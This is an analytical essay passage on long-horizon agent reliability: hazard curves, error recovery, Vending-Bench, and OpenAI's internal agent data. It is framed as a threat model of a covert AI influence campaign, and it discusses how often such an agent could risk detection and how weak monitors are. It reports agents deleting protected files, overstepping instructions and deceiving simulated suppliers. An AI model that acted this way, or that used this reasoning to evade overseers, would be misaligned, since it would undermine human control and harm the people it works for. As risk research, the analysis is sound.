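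Zhao also proved a more general result for tasks that differ in difficulty and whose hazard follows a Weibull curve with shape k. With a suitable spread of difficulties, the combined results can exactly follow a log-logistic curve of slope β, as long as k is at least β. A curve with a slope of 0.8 could therefore come from tasks with a shape of 0.8, 1 or 2, for which the hazard falls, stays constant or rises, respectively. Collecting more results of the same kind would not distinguish these cases, because all three give the same curve.

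A log-logistic curve leaves all these possibilities open whenever its 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon. METR's first estimates for GPT-5 meet this condition, with a ratio of less than a fifth.

The all-or-nothing results that METR and Nguyen and Fithian found on repeated runs are direct evidence that tasks of similar length differ in difficulty. This mix of easier and harder tasks probably causes at least some of the apparent fall in the hazard, but a curve of success against task length can't show how much.

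### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on the same task, which provides some of the missing information. If agents failed purely by luck, success on one run of a task wouldn't help predict the result of the next. If failure depended entirely on the task, an agent would get the same result on every run of it.

Zhao worked out how the agreement between runs relates to the shape of the hazard within a task. Let Z stand for the difficulty of a task, so that a task with twice the Z has twice the hazard throughout. An agent's chance of success on one run is

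$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$$

where s sets the scale. The chance of succeeding on two separate runs is p², which doubles the exponent. Making the task longer by a factor of 2^(1/k) also doubles the exponent. Averaged over tasks, the chance that two runs both succeed is therefore the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long:

$$S_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t)$$

If the hazard is constant (k = 1), succeeding twice at a task is as hard as succeeding once at a task twice as long. If the hazard rises during the task, with k = 2, succeeding twice is only as hard as succeeding once at a task about 1.4 times as long, because the later part of a long task is riskier than a fresh start. If the hazard falls, with k = 1/2, succeeding twice is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long.

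Zhao applied this method to about 64,000 runs that METR had published from its two task suites. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard. Among the stronger models, those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the hazard appeared to rise for all five on the original suite and for nine of ten on the January 2026 suite. The median estimate on the newer suite corresponds to a k of about 1.9, which would make the second half of a task nearly three times as risky as the first.

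But this finding is fragile. When Zhao kept only tasks timed from actual human attempts, evidence of a rising hazard remained for three of the five models on the original suite and none of the ten on the newer one. Runs launched together might also share a technical fault, which would make their results agree for reasons unrelated to the task. When Zhao compared only runs from different batches, a rising hazard still appeared for all five models on the original suite and for three of the five on the newer suite that had enough data for this check.

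Zhao also cites an anonymous paper, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact* (2026), which analysed METR's repeated runs by another method and again found shapes above 1. The case for a falling hazard within tasks now looks weak, but the evidence does not establish a rising one.

### Whether the start of a long task is as hard as a short task

Comparing tasks of different lengths can show how the hazard changes within a task only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. This may not be true. An agent redesigning a large program may face a harder first hour than one fixing a small bug, because it has more to read. If longer tasks are harder from the start, success will fall more steeply with length even if the hazard stays constant within each task.

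METR's published results show whether a run succeeded but not how far it got before going wrong. Zhao proved that such results generally can't reveal when it is wrong to assume that each short task is like the beginning of a longer one. As long as success falls with length, one can always draw a single survival curve through the results, even if that assumption is false.

To test the assumption, Zhao ran four experiments on an arithmetic task in which every step has a checkable answer. The model receives a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step it multiplies the current number by the next entry in one list and adds the next entry in the other. The first 24 steps of each 48-step problem are the same as the 24-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those steps must come from how the longer problem is presented or what else it requires.

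In the pilot, the small open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48, a drop of 15.5 percentage points on identical arithmetic. Two more experiments with the same model found drops of 9.5 to 14 points. In the fourth experiment, Zhao used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and doubled the length from 48 steps to 96, which lowered accuracy on the first 48 steps by 31.5 points.

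In the steps that shorter and longer tasks shared, most of the extra errors Qwen3-8B made on the longer tasks came towards the end. In one experiment, among runs still correct after step 18, 1.8% went wrong in the next six steps if the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% if it continued to step 48.

Zhao then separated the effect of a longer input from that of a longer request by giving the models lists for 48 steps but asking for only the first 24 values. The longer lists lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 11.5 points, even though they added only 144 tokens (words or pieces of words) to the prompt, which is very little for current models. Asking for all 48 values made little further difference, although an earlier experiment had found a small effect. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half of the drop in accuracy and the longer request for roughly another third. Some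 of the longer request's effect came from runs that gave no readable answer, but about eight points remained when Zhao excluded those runs.

The experiments also showed the hazard rising within a run. If it had not risen, the share of runs that got all 48 steps right would have been at least 49 percentage points higher in each experiment with Qwen3-8B. This comparison uses two points in the same runs, so it does not depend on the assumption about early steps. When Zhao gave the model the correct value at step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to roughly the level of a short task. Doing the same in real work requires knowing that the halfway result is right.

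These were two fairly small models doing sums without tools, and their results don't show that METR's longer tasks are harder from the first step. But the results do show that the assumption can fail in a way that makes a hazard seem to rise more steeply than it does. The rising hazard in METR's data could therefore be partly or wholly due to long tasks being harder throughout.

### A year of work at a 27-hour horizon

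We can apply these curves to a task that takes a person a year, with a length t of 2,000 hours. If the 50% horizon h is 27 hours, t/h is about 74.

| Curve | Chance of success | 40-hour task | 2,000-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | $2^{-t/h}$ | 36% | 5 in 10²³ |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | $2^{-(t/h)^{0.6}}$ | 42% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | $\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{0.8}}$ | 42% | 3% |

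All three curves give a 50% chance of success on a 27-hour task, and their values are still close for a 40-hour week of work. For a work-year, they differ by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

If the agent has completed 25 weeks of the task without failing, its chance of failing in the 26th week is 64% under a constant hazard, 13% on the Weibull curve and 3% on the log-logistic curve. No one has measured failure rates this far into a task, and METR warned that its January suite did not meaningfully constrain the long end of the curve.

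The shape of the curve also matters within each family. A Weibull shape of 0.9, the top of Hamilton's range for leading models, lowers the chance of success on the 2,000-hour task to about 3 in 10¹⁵. Hamilton's estimate for people, 0.37, raises it to about 3%. An error of a factor of two in the headline horizon matters much less than not knowing the shape of the curve's tail. If the true horizon were 54 hours instead of 27, the log-logistic figure would rise from 3% to 5%, and the Weibull figure would rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 400.

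A 3% chance of success on year-long tasks could mean different things. The agent might have a 3% chance on every such task, in which case a hundred independent attempts would give about a 95% chance of at least one success. Or it might always succeed on 3% of the tasks and always fail on the rest, in which case a hundred copies working on the same task would do no better than one. METR's repeated runs suggest that agents fall between these extremes, at least on tasks of a few hours. The number of copies a company runs is therefore a poor guide to the chance that one of them completes a given long campaign.

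The mixture of easy and hard tasks also raises doubts about using the log-logistic figure for a campaign. If the curve has a long tail because some tasks are easy throughout, the 3% applies to projects that stay easy for 2,000 hours. A campaign of influence would probably involve many kinds of work. Suppose it consisted of 50 week-long jobs whose difficulties were unrelated, and the agent had to succeed at all of them on the first attempt. The log-logistic curve gives a 42% chance for each job, and so about 2 in 10¹⁹ for all 50. The chance would be much higher if the agent could recognise a failed week and redo the work.

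The curves differ less in the horizon they imply an agent would need. For a 10% chance of completing a 2,000-hour task, the necessary horizon is about 600 hours under a constant hazard, 270 on the Weibull curve and 130 on the log-logistic curve, a range of a little more than two doublings. For a 90% chance, the constant hazard gives the shortest horizon instead of the longest, at about 13,000 hours, compared with 31,000 on the log-logistic curve and 46,000 on the Weibull curve. These horizons range from roughly seven to 23 work-years. A system that could tolerate many failed attempts might try at the lower horizons, while one that expected a single failure to expose it would have reason to wait until its horizon was closer to the higher figures.

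## Experiments on where long runs go wrong and whether agents recover

The curves for a year-long task are based only on whether each run passes or fails, so an agent that makes a mistake in the third week and repairs it in the fourth counts the same as one that makes no mistakes. Several recent studies examine individual steps to find where agents first go wrong and what happens afterwards. Most of the tasks in these studies take a person minutes or hours, so the results are better evidence about how failures develop than about how often an agent would fail over a year.

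### How one mistake leads to another

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) started from the same arithmetic as the constant-hazard model and drew an optimistic conclusion. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99.90% to 99.95% makes almost no difference on a short test, but it doubles the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success. The length of tasks agents can finish could therefore keep growing exponentially even as accuracy per step improves by less and less.

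The researchers then tested whether the error rate per step is constant. They gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, so any failure is an error in carrying out the instructions. Seven open models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters did the task without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

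The models also became less accurate as the run went on, which may have been because the text they had to read was getting longer or because it now contained their own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total. Accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they too did worse after a flawed one. Because the researchers planted the errors, hard problems producing more mistakes can't explain the result.

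Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. Qwen3 models that did this were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training by trial and error makes these models less likely to continue the pattern in the preceding text. The models may also benefit from approaching each turn afresh, since the software deletes their old reasoning. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

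Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, while large models that answered directly managed no more than six. Most leading agents now reason before they act, so copying their own errors is probably a smaller obstacle than it was for models without reasoning. In real work, though, a mistake can also remain in a file or plan that the agent keeps using.

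### Planning errors and forgotten instructions

The addition task left out planning, which causes many failures in more realistic work. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark, HORIZON, to study what happens as a task gains more parts. They define a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions that would complete it, so an agent that takes 50 actions and fails at a purchase that needs only eight has failed a short task. They lengthened tasks by inserting steps that the agent could not skip, such as permission checks, or by joining several tasks together.

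Models from the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families produced more than 3,100 trajectories on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. Success held up fairly well for the first few parts added to a task, then dropped sharply. The drop came very early on web tasks, while operating-system and database tasks could grow further before agents began to fail at most of them.

A language model sorted the failures into seven overlapping types, after its labels closely matched a human's on 40 trial cases. Bad sub-plans, limited memory and forgotten instructions accounted for a substantial share of the failures. Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. However, their main chart breaks the failures down by setting, not length, so it doesn't show that change.

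The forgotten instructions are the most relevant to a long campaign, because the agent could often still see them. In one example, a user told an agent not to modify sensitive system files. Later in the task, the agent wrote and ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. Another agent was told never to touch a company's payment tables, but eventually proposed removing an index from them as part of a clean-up.

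This is close to goal drift, in which an agent gradually stops pursuing the goal it was given. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists drift among the typical failures of long runs. But the agent that deleted the system file may still have been pursuing its assigned goal, having lost only a restriction on how to pursue it. Measuring goal drift would mean tracking how much of the agent's behaviour still served the goal as the run went on, especially when something else competed for its attention. HORIZON's failure labels don't measure this, so we can't use them to estimate how long an agent would keep a purpose.

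For a covert campaign, forgetting a restriction could be worse than briefly forgetting the goal. An agent could waste a week on something irrelevant and then resume its campaign, but it would have to follow a rule such as "never mention this in the shared log" every time.

### Whether errors cluster in longer tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that agents' errors are correlated, so an agent that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. They gave ten open models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person anywhere from under five minutes to more than two hours. Each model tried every task three times with each of two scaffolds, producing 23,392 completed runs. With the standard scaffold, average success fell from 76.3% on the shortest tasks to 52.1% on the longest.

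Comparing this decline with what independent errors would produce suggests that errors are correlated. The model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. Khanal and colleagues treat a task of between 30 minutes and two hours as equivalent to four short ones, so independent errors would give a success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%. The actual rate was 22%.

But that model is unusual. The same calculation, applied to the published scores of all ten models, predicts an average of 46% on these tasks, while their actual average was 50.5%. Eight of the ten did better than the prediction. In the same study, GLM-4.5 Air ended 25% of its runs on the longest tasks before completing the first part, up from 1% on the shortest. Khanal and colleagues take this as a sign of correlated errors, but it could just as well mean that the long tasks were harder from the start, which Zhao's arithmetic experiments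 showed can happen.

The study is more informative about which long tasks are difficult. On a partial-credit scale from 0 to 1, average software scores fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but document-processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length need 15 to 25. The time a task takes a person can therefore be a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to make a mistake.

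The second scaffold gave agents a notepad and showed them its contents at every step. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, it helped none of the ten models and made six perform worse. Writing and rereading notes used up steps and space that the agents needed for the task. This suggests that plans relying on handover notes, like that of the agent in the finance department, may be harder to carry out. But each run was a single session, so the agents could often manage without notes, whereas an agent that starts afresh every quarter would need them.

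### The first mistake and what follows it

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence on recovery. The researchers collected 2,518 runs, including 1,851 from computer-use tasks in a terminal, 565 from software repair and 102 from biological data analysis. The average run had between 10 and 33 steps, depending on the field, and the longest had 200. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, judging every step by what the agent knew at the time. The researchers counted a run as a recovery if the agent solved the task despite that mistake.

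Agents recovered in 30.5% of these runs. In 38.5%, they never acknowledged that anything had gone wrong. When they noticed a mistake, it was usually because the computer had returned an error message. Without one, they caught the mistake only about one time in seven.

| | Software repair | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a step is wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Chance that a step is wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
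| Runs that solve the task despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

New mistakes were fairly rare, but a wrong step was often followed by another. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the main danger in a long task is the agent's failure to correct its first mistake, more than the number of mistakes it makes. One error causes the next less often than the table suggests, because wrong steps are concentrated in runs on hard tasks, where the next step would often be wrong anyway. In about 43% of failed runs, the trouble built up gradually, with no single turning point.

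The difference in recovery seems to come mainly from feedback. Software agents overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases, but a failing test often alerted them and a passing test confirmed the repair. Computer-use agents usually noticed that something was wrong but had less feedback on whether they had fixed it. The two sets of tasks also differed in difficulty and in the models used, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Still, the explanation fits research that Chen and colleagues cite, which found that models do not reliably improve their reasoning when they check it without outside information.

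Agents can ignore useful feedback too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the mistaken belief before the task failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. None of the agents' attempted repairs removed the error, but this overstates how often repairs fail, because the sample excluded runs that a repair had saved.

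Software can make up for some of this. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to find mistakes in trajectories. When Scout chose among several attempts at each task, success on one set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. An agent can use this method when a failed attempt has no consequences, as in a test environment, but it can't try several approaches on the same manager and keep only the one that worked.

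### Running a business for a simulated year

Recovery matters more when a bad decision can affect months of later work. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests this by having an agent run a simulated vending-machine business for a year, starting with $500. The agent must find suppliers, order stock by email and set prices, and its score is its final bank balance. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a run covers many millions of tokens, and the second version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds.

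Wang, Wen and colleagues report that every model had some runs that failed in the original version. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515 in the harder version, with a margin of about $1,074 across five runs. If even one run had ended with nothing, the margin would have been well over $3,000. So the best agent could apparently run a simple business for a simulated year without the failures that had affected every earlier model.

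Other recent models earned less. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports averages of $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, which made less than its predecessor, Opus 5. All three are far below the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn, which suggests that staying in business for a year is easier than running the business well.

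A low score doesn't always mean an agent lost track of what it was doing. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth. It suspected throughout that it was in a test and treated supplier failures and customer complaints as traps. It also placed only small orders, so it missed wholesale prices. Such caution would reduce profits, but it might be an advantage in a covert campaign.

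In the Andon Labs tests, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Opus 5.5 also deceived suppliers. Grok concealed duplicate shipments and wrote this down as a policy, which suggests that notes can help an agent keep up a dishonest practice over many transactions. However, the suppliers were simulated, and the written policy was evidence of the deception.

A simulated year also involves much less work than a real work-year, because the decisions are mostly simple and similar and the simulation skips the waiting. An agent that forgets an order can place another one, and a bad month still leaves time to recover. Vending-Bench is good evidence that agents can survive many small setbacks, but it provides little evidence about how they would handle a campaign that a single mistake could end.

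### Mistakes that an agent cannot take back

If agents can catch and undo their errors, long efforts become feasible well before agents can work flawlessly. Suppose an agent errs on a fraction ε of its steps. A share q of these errors is irreversible and fatal to the task, and the agent catches and repairs a share r of the others in time. The chance that a given step ruins the task is then

$$\varepsilon\,[\,q + (1-q)(1-r)\,]$$

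An agent that makes an error on 1% of its steps and repairs no errors has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it can repair 95% of its errors, that length rises to 1,386 steps. But if 10% of the errors are irreversible and it repairs 95% of the rest, the length is only about 478 steps, and even repairing all of the rest would raise it only to 693. Past a certain point, becoming better at recovery helps very little, and the agent has to avoid irreversible errors to complete longer tasks.

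The recovery rates in the experiments can't be used directly as r in this formula, because they describe whole runs rather than individual errors. But agents do make errors of both kinds. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their trajectories, 75% of them irreversible. In one run, an agent that had run out of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment, destroying weeks of computation, and the benchmark still counted the task as solved.

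Restoring an agent to an earlier state often would not fix what went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that it would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, and that in 56 the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent would have cleared its false belief, but it would not have restored the account's name or removed the message from the recipient's inbox.

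A covert campaign would involve many ordinary errors that an agent could correct. The finance agent might make a mistake in a forecast and fix it, or be refused a wider role and ask again next quarter. Its visible work would also get plenty of feedback, because managers complain about bad analysis. Agents' competence at the job itself could improve much as it has in software.

Errors of concealment can be harder to undo. Once a manager has read an incriminating message, the agent can't make them forget it, and deleting the message may create more evidence. The agent also may not know that it has made an error, because a person who becomes suspicious may start checking the logs without saying anything. The computer-use agents, by contrast, usually knew that they had made a mistake.

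Not every such slip would get the agent caught. The strongest of the six models Rahman and colleagues tested as monitors found the first mistake in only 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. Overseers who see agents make odd mistakes every day might also dismiss a revealing one as another accident. But they could recheck a stored log later, perhaps after a year and with a better monitor.

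Most errors in a covert campaign would probably be reversible, but most of those that decided whether it survived would not be. Progress on long software tasks, where tests reveal errors and agents can try again, is therefore likely to overstate progress towards such a campaign. The size of the overstatement depends on how often the agent has to risk exposure. If each risky step had a 5% chance of ending the campaign, an agent that took one every quarter would have a 66% chance of lasting two years. The chance would be 29% with one step a month and about 0.5% with one a week. The agent would have good reason to take very few such steps and spend the rest of its time on honest work, as in Christiano's account of a system that gains influence by being useful.

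## Whether benchmark results hold in other fields and in real work

Most of the finance agent's work would be honest, but it would be very different from METR's tasks. A good budget memo depends on knowledge that nobody writes down, such as which manager distrusts which forecast. No program can score the memo. The agent learns whether the memo worked at the next quarterly meeting, so it gets eight results to learn from in two years, while a software agent can run its tests hundreds of times in an afternoon.

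METR's time horizons come mostly from software problems with a clear goal and a checkable answer. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that people nevertheless share METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. Replacing them would require agents to do well at a much wider range of work.

### Time horizons in other fields

In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR looked beyond its own suite to benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming, computer use, video and driving. The data were often less detailed than METR's own. Where a benchmark gave only a model's overall score, METR estimated how long the tasks take people and found the horizon that best explained the score.

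In mid-2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming problems. These horizons were doubling every two to six months, so METR's software suite was fairly typical. When agents had to operate websites and desktop programs, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. That gap equals five to seven doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

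METR doubted that a time horizon meant much for questions about videos. A person needs an hour to watch an hour-long video, but models answered questions about long videos almost as well as questions about short ones. In office work, too, the time a task takes a person could be a poor measure of its difficulty for an agent. An analyst might need two days to read 500 pages of old budgets that an agent could read in a few minutes, but a five-minute conversation with a suspicious auditor might be much harder for the agent.

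The study gives good reason to expect rapid growth outside software, though from very different starting points. But most of its benchmarks have an answer key, so they vary the subject more than the kind of feedback. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* raises the same concern about the recent speed-up in AI progress, which it found on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have targeted both fields, and computers can easily check the answers, which makes them well suited to training by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

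Kwa and colleagues had tried to study this difference within METR's own suite. They rated the longer tasks on 16 properties that make real work messy, such as whether the agent could make an irreversible mistake, whether its surroundings changed while it worked, and whether it had to coordinate with others. Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict, but they improved at about the same pace on the messier half as on the tidier half. This mildly supports extending the trend to real work, though even the messier half consisted of self-contained problems that a program could score.

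### Passing the tests and doing the whole job

Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but when reviewers read its code as project maintainers would, they found none of it acceptable without changes.

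The code that passed the tests usually did its main job, but it had faults the tests did not measure, such as missing documentation, untidy formatting, and too few new tests to protect the code from later changes. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to bring passing code up to standard, about a third of the time needed to do the whole task by hand. The agent therefore saved a good deal of work, even though none of its code met the stricter standard.

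Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 and newer agents write much better code, so the exact figures are out of date. But the cause of the drop may persist. If developers train agents on what a program can check, agents will tend to improve fastest at passing those checks and more slowly at whatever else a careful reader would want.

A manager reads a budget memo as a whole and might stop trusting an agent whose figures were right but whose proposals ignored how the company worked.

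### Work without an answer key

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers scored the results. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. But METR described newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Apparently, a design can meet METR's bar without being one its own staff would want to use.

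Designing an evaluation is a fair test of judgment because a bad design can look fine for a long time. The designer has to guess what will be informative, and may learn whether the guess was right only after many people have spent weeks running the evaluation.

The other task asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Two months earlier, METR (2026) had used a test of this general type in its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. Redwood Research's test, *Language Model Conceptual Argumentation*, has 560 texts that each take a position and 1,461 arguments against them, on subjects such as decision theory and AI safety. Epoch AI explains that people in these fields often disagree about the right conclusion but can still judge how good an argument is. At least one expert rated each argument, and a model scores well if its ratings rise and fall with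 the experts'.

Strategic decisions are similar in that someone choosing between two plans for the coming year can't look up which will work and has to compare the reasons for each.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on checkable ones, but the rate of improvement on hard-to-score tasks is much less certain. Matt Putz, who worked on the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish, Newsroom America reports. So METR has found a weakness in current models but has no doubling time for judgment to compare with the 3.6 months for checkable tasks. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who welcomed the new tasks, was not surprised that models fell short on them.

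In a June report, METR (2026) described testing Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but on a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

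An agent that made this kind of mistake in a long campaign, by choosing the wrong measure of success at the start, might spend a year collecting permissions that gave it no real control, and the quarterly meetings might not reveal the error.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI and Google

Companies' own records include some of the messier work that benchmarks leave out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined tasks that the company's researchers gave coding agents between January and July. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose over the period. But over the latest six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks estimated at four to eight hours.

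OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) gave estimates for tasks that agents finished without human intervention. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) lists the main estimates.

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March | Finished unaided, October |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

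The unaided rate is more relevant to a covert effort, because a researcher who steps in to help the agent also looks at what it has been doing.

Agents' success depended heavily on the type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a finished model. The overall success rate can therefore change with the mix of tasks, even if the agents stay the same. If the two kinds of task were equally common, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If only a quarter of the tasks were checks, they would succeed about 39% of the time.

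OpenAI's mix of tasks changed between March and October. The Rundown AI notes that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. The change could also have hidden some improvement, because OpenAI's September report found that researchers delegated more high-level and longer work as the year went on. The published rates don't show which effect was larger.

The September analysis also excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These tasks probably had vaguer goals or slower feedback, and METR found models to be weaker on tasks like that. If so, the reported success rates are higher than they would be for research work as a whole.

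OpenAI sorted agents' output into six phases of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. This doesn't establish how much influence agents had over plans, since a one-line decision can lead to ten thousand lines of code. But OpenAI also states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In November, the researchers it interviewed criticised agents' research judgment. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though they said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

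Reliance on agents grew quickly despite these weaknesses. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, and by October the figure was 5.7 per researcher. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents.

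Researchers found the agents useful and asked their colleagues for help less often, without any agent having to plan it. This is much like the early stage of Christiano's scenario. An agent can become hard to replace well before its judgment is good enough for strategy.

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research and development. Agents were automating some components of the work, but people remained involved.

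### Benchmark horizons against internal horizons

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the companies' records contradict the benchmark trend. He converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, into METR 80% horizons. He compares these with 80% horizons based on OpenAI's November data and figures from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. When he matches the models, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

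Naam also gives a larger pair of ratios, based on his reconstruction of the frontier, the best performance by any developer's model. He puts the frontier horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google's (about nine minutes). For the original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very fast AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

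An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is compatible with agents finishing 46% of tasks that take two to four hours. We can fit METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the two ranges of task length as 2.8 and 5.7 hours (their geometric midpoints).

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's rates | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
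| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

This calculation is rough because it uses two results per month and the 80% horizons lie far below the range those results cover. But the October figure of 16 minutes is close to the 12 minutes Naam obtained in a different way.

The calculation also suggests an explanation for another of Naam's claims, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's 3.6 months, but the 80% horizon hardly grew because success rates now decline more gradually as tasks get longer. Agents got much better at tasks of several hours without becoming much more dependable on short ones. On METR's original suite, by contrast, the two horizons had grown at almost the same rate. If the internal pattern is real, the dependability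 that covert work requires is growing much more slowly than the 50% horizon.

### How much of the gap survives

Naam discusses three objections in an addendum: that the capabilities index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the others, and that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible.

The choice of index has a large effect on the bigger ratios. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is a 50% horizon, and the corresponding 80% horizon is probably between three and seven hours. Naam's 26.7 hours is several times longer than that 80% horizon. Dividing METR's three to seven hours by OpenAI's 12 minutes gives a ratio between 15 and 35, so the index may account for about half of the 33-fold gap, or for none of it.

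A lead by Anthropic could help explain why the frontier ratio is 133 when the ratio for matched models is 33. It can't explain the 33, because that figure compares OpenAI's models with benchmark predictions for the same models. It is hard to tell from outside whether Anthropic's agents do better in real work. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings, so we can't compare this figure with OpenAI's 46%.

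METR, which had unusually good access to Anthropic's internal evidence, estimated that the company's models were improving on clearly defined benchmark tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate. It thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam calls this irresponsible. The redactions also leave outsiders without an internal 80% horizon for Anthropic to compare with the other two.

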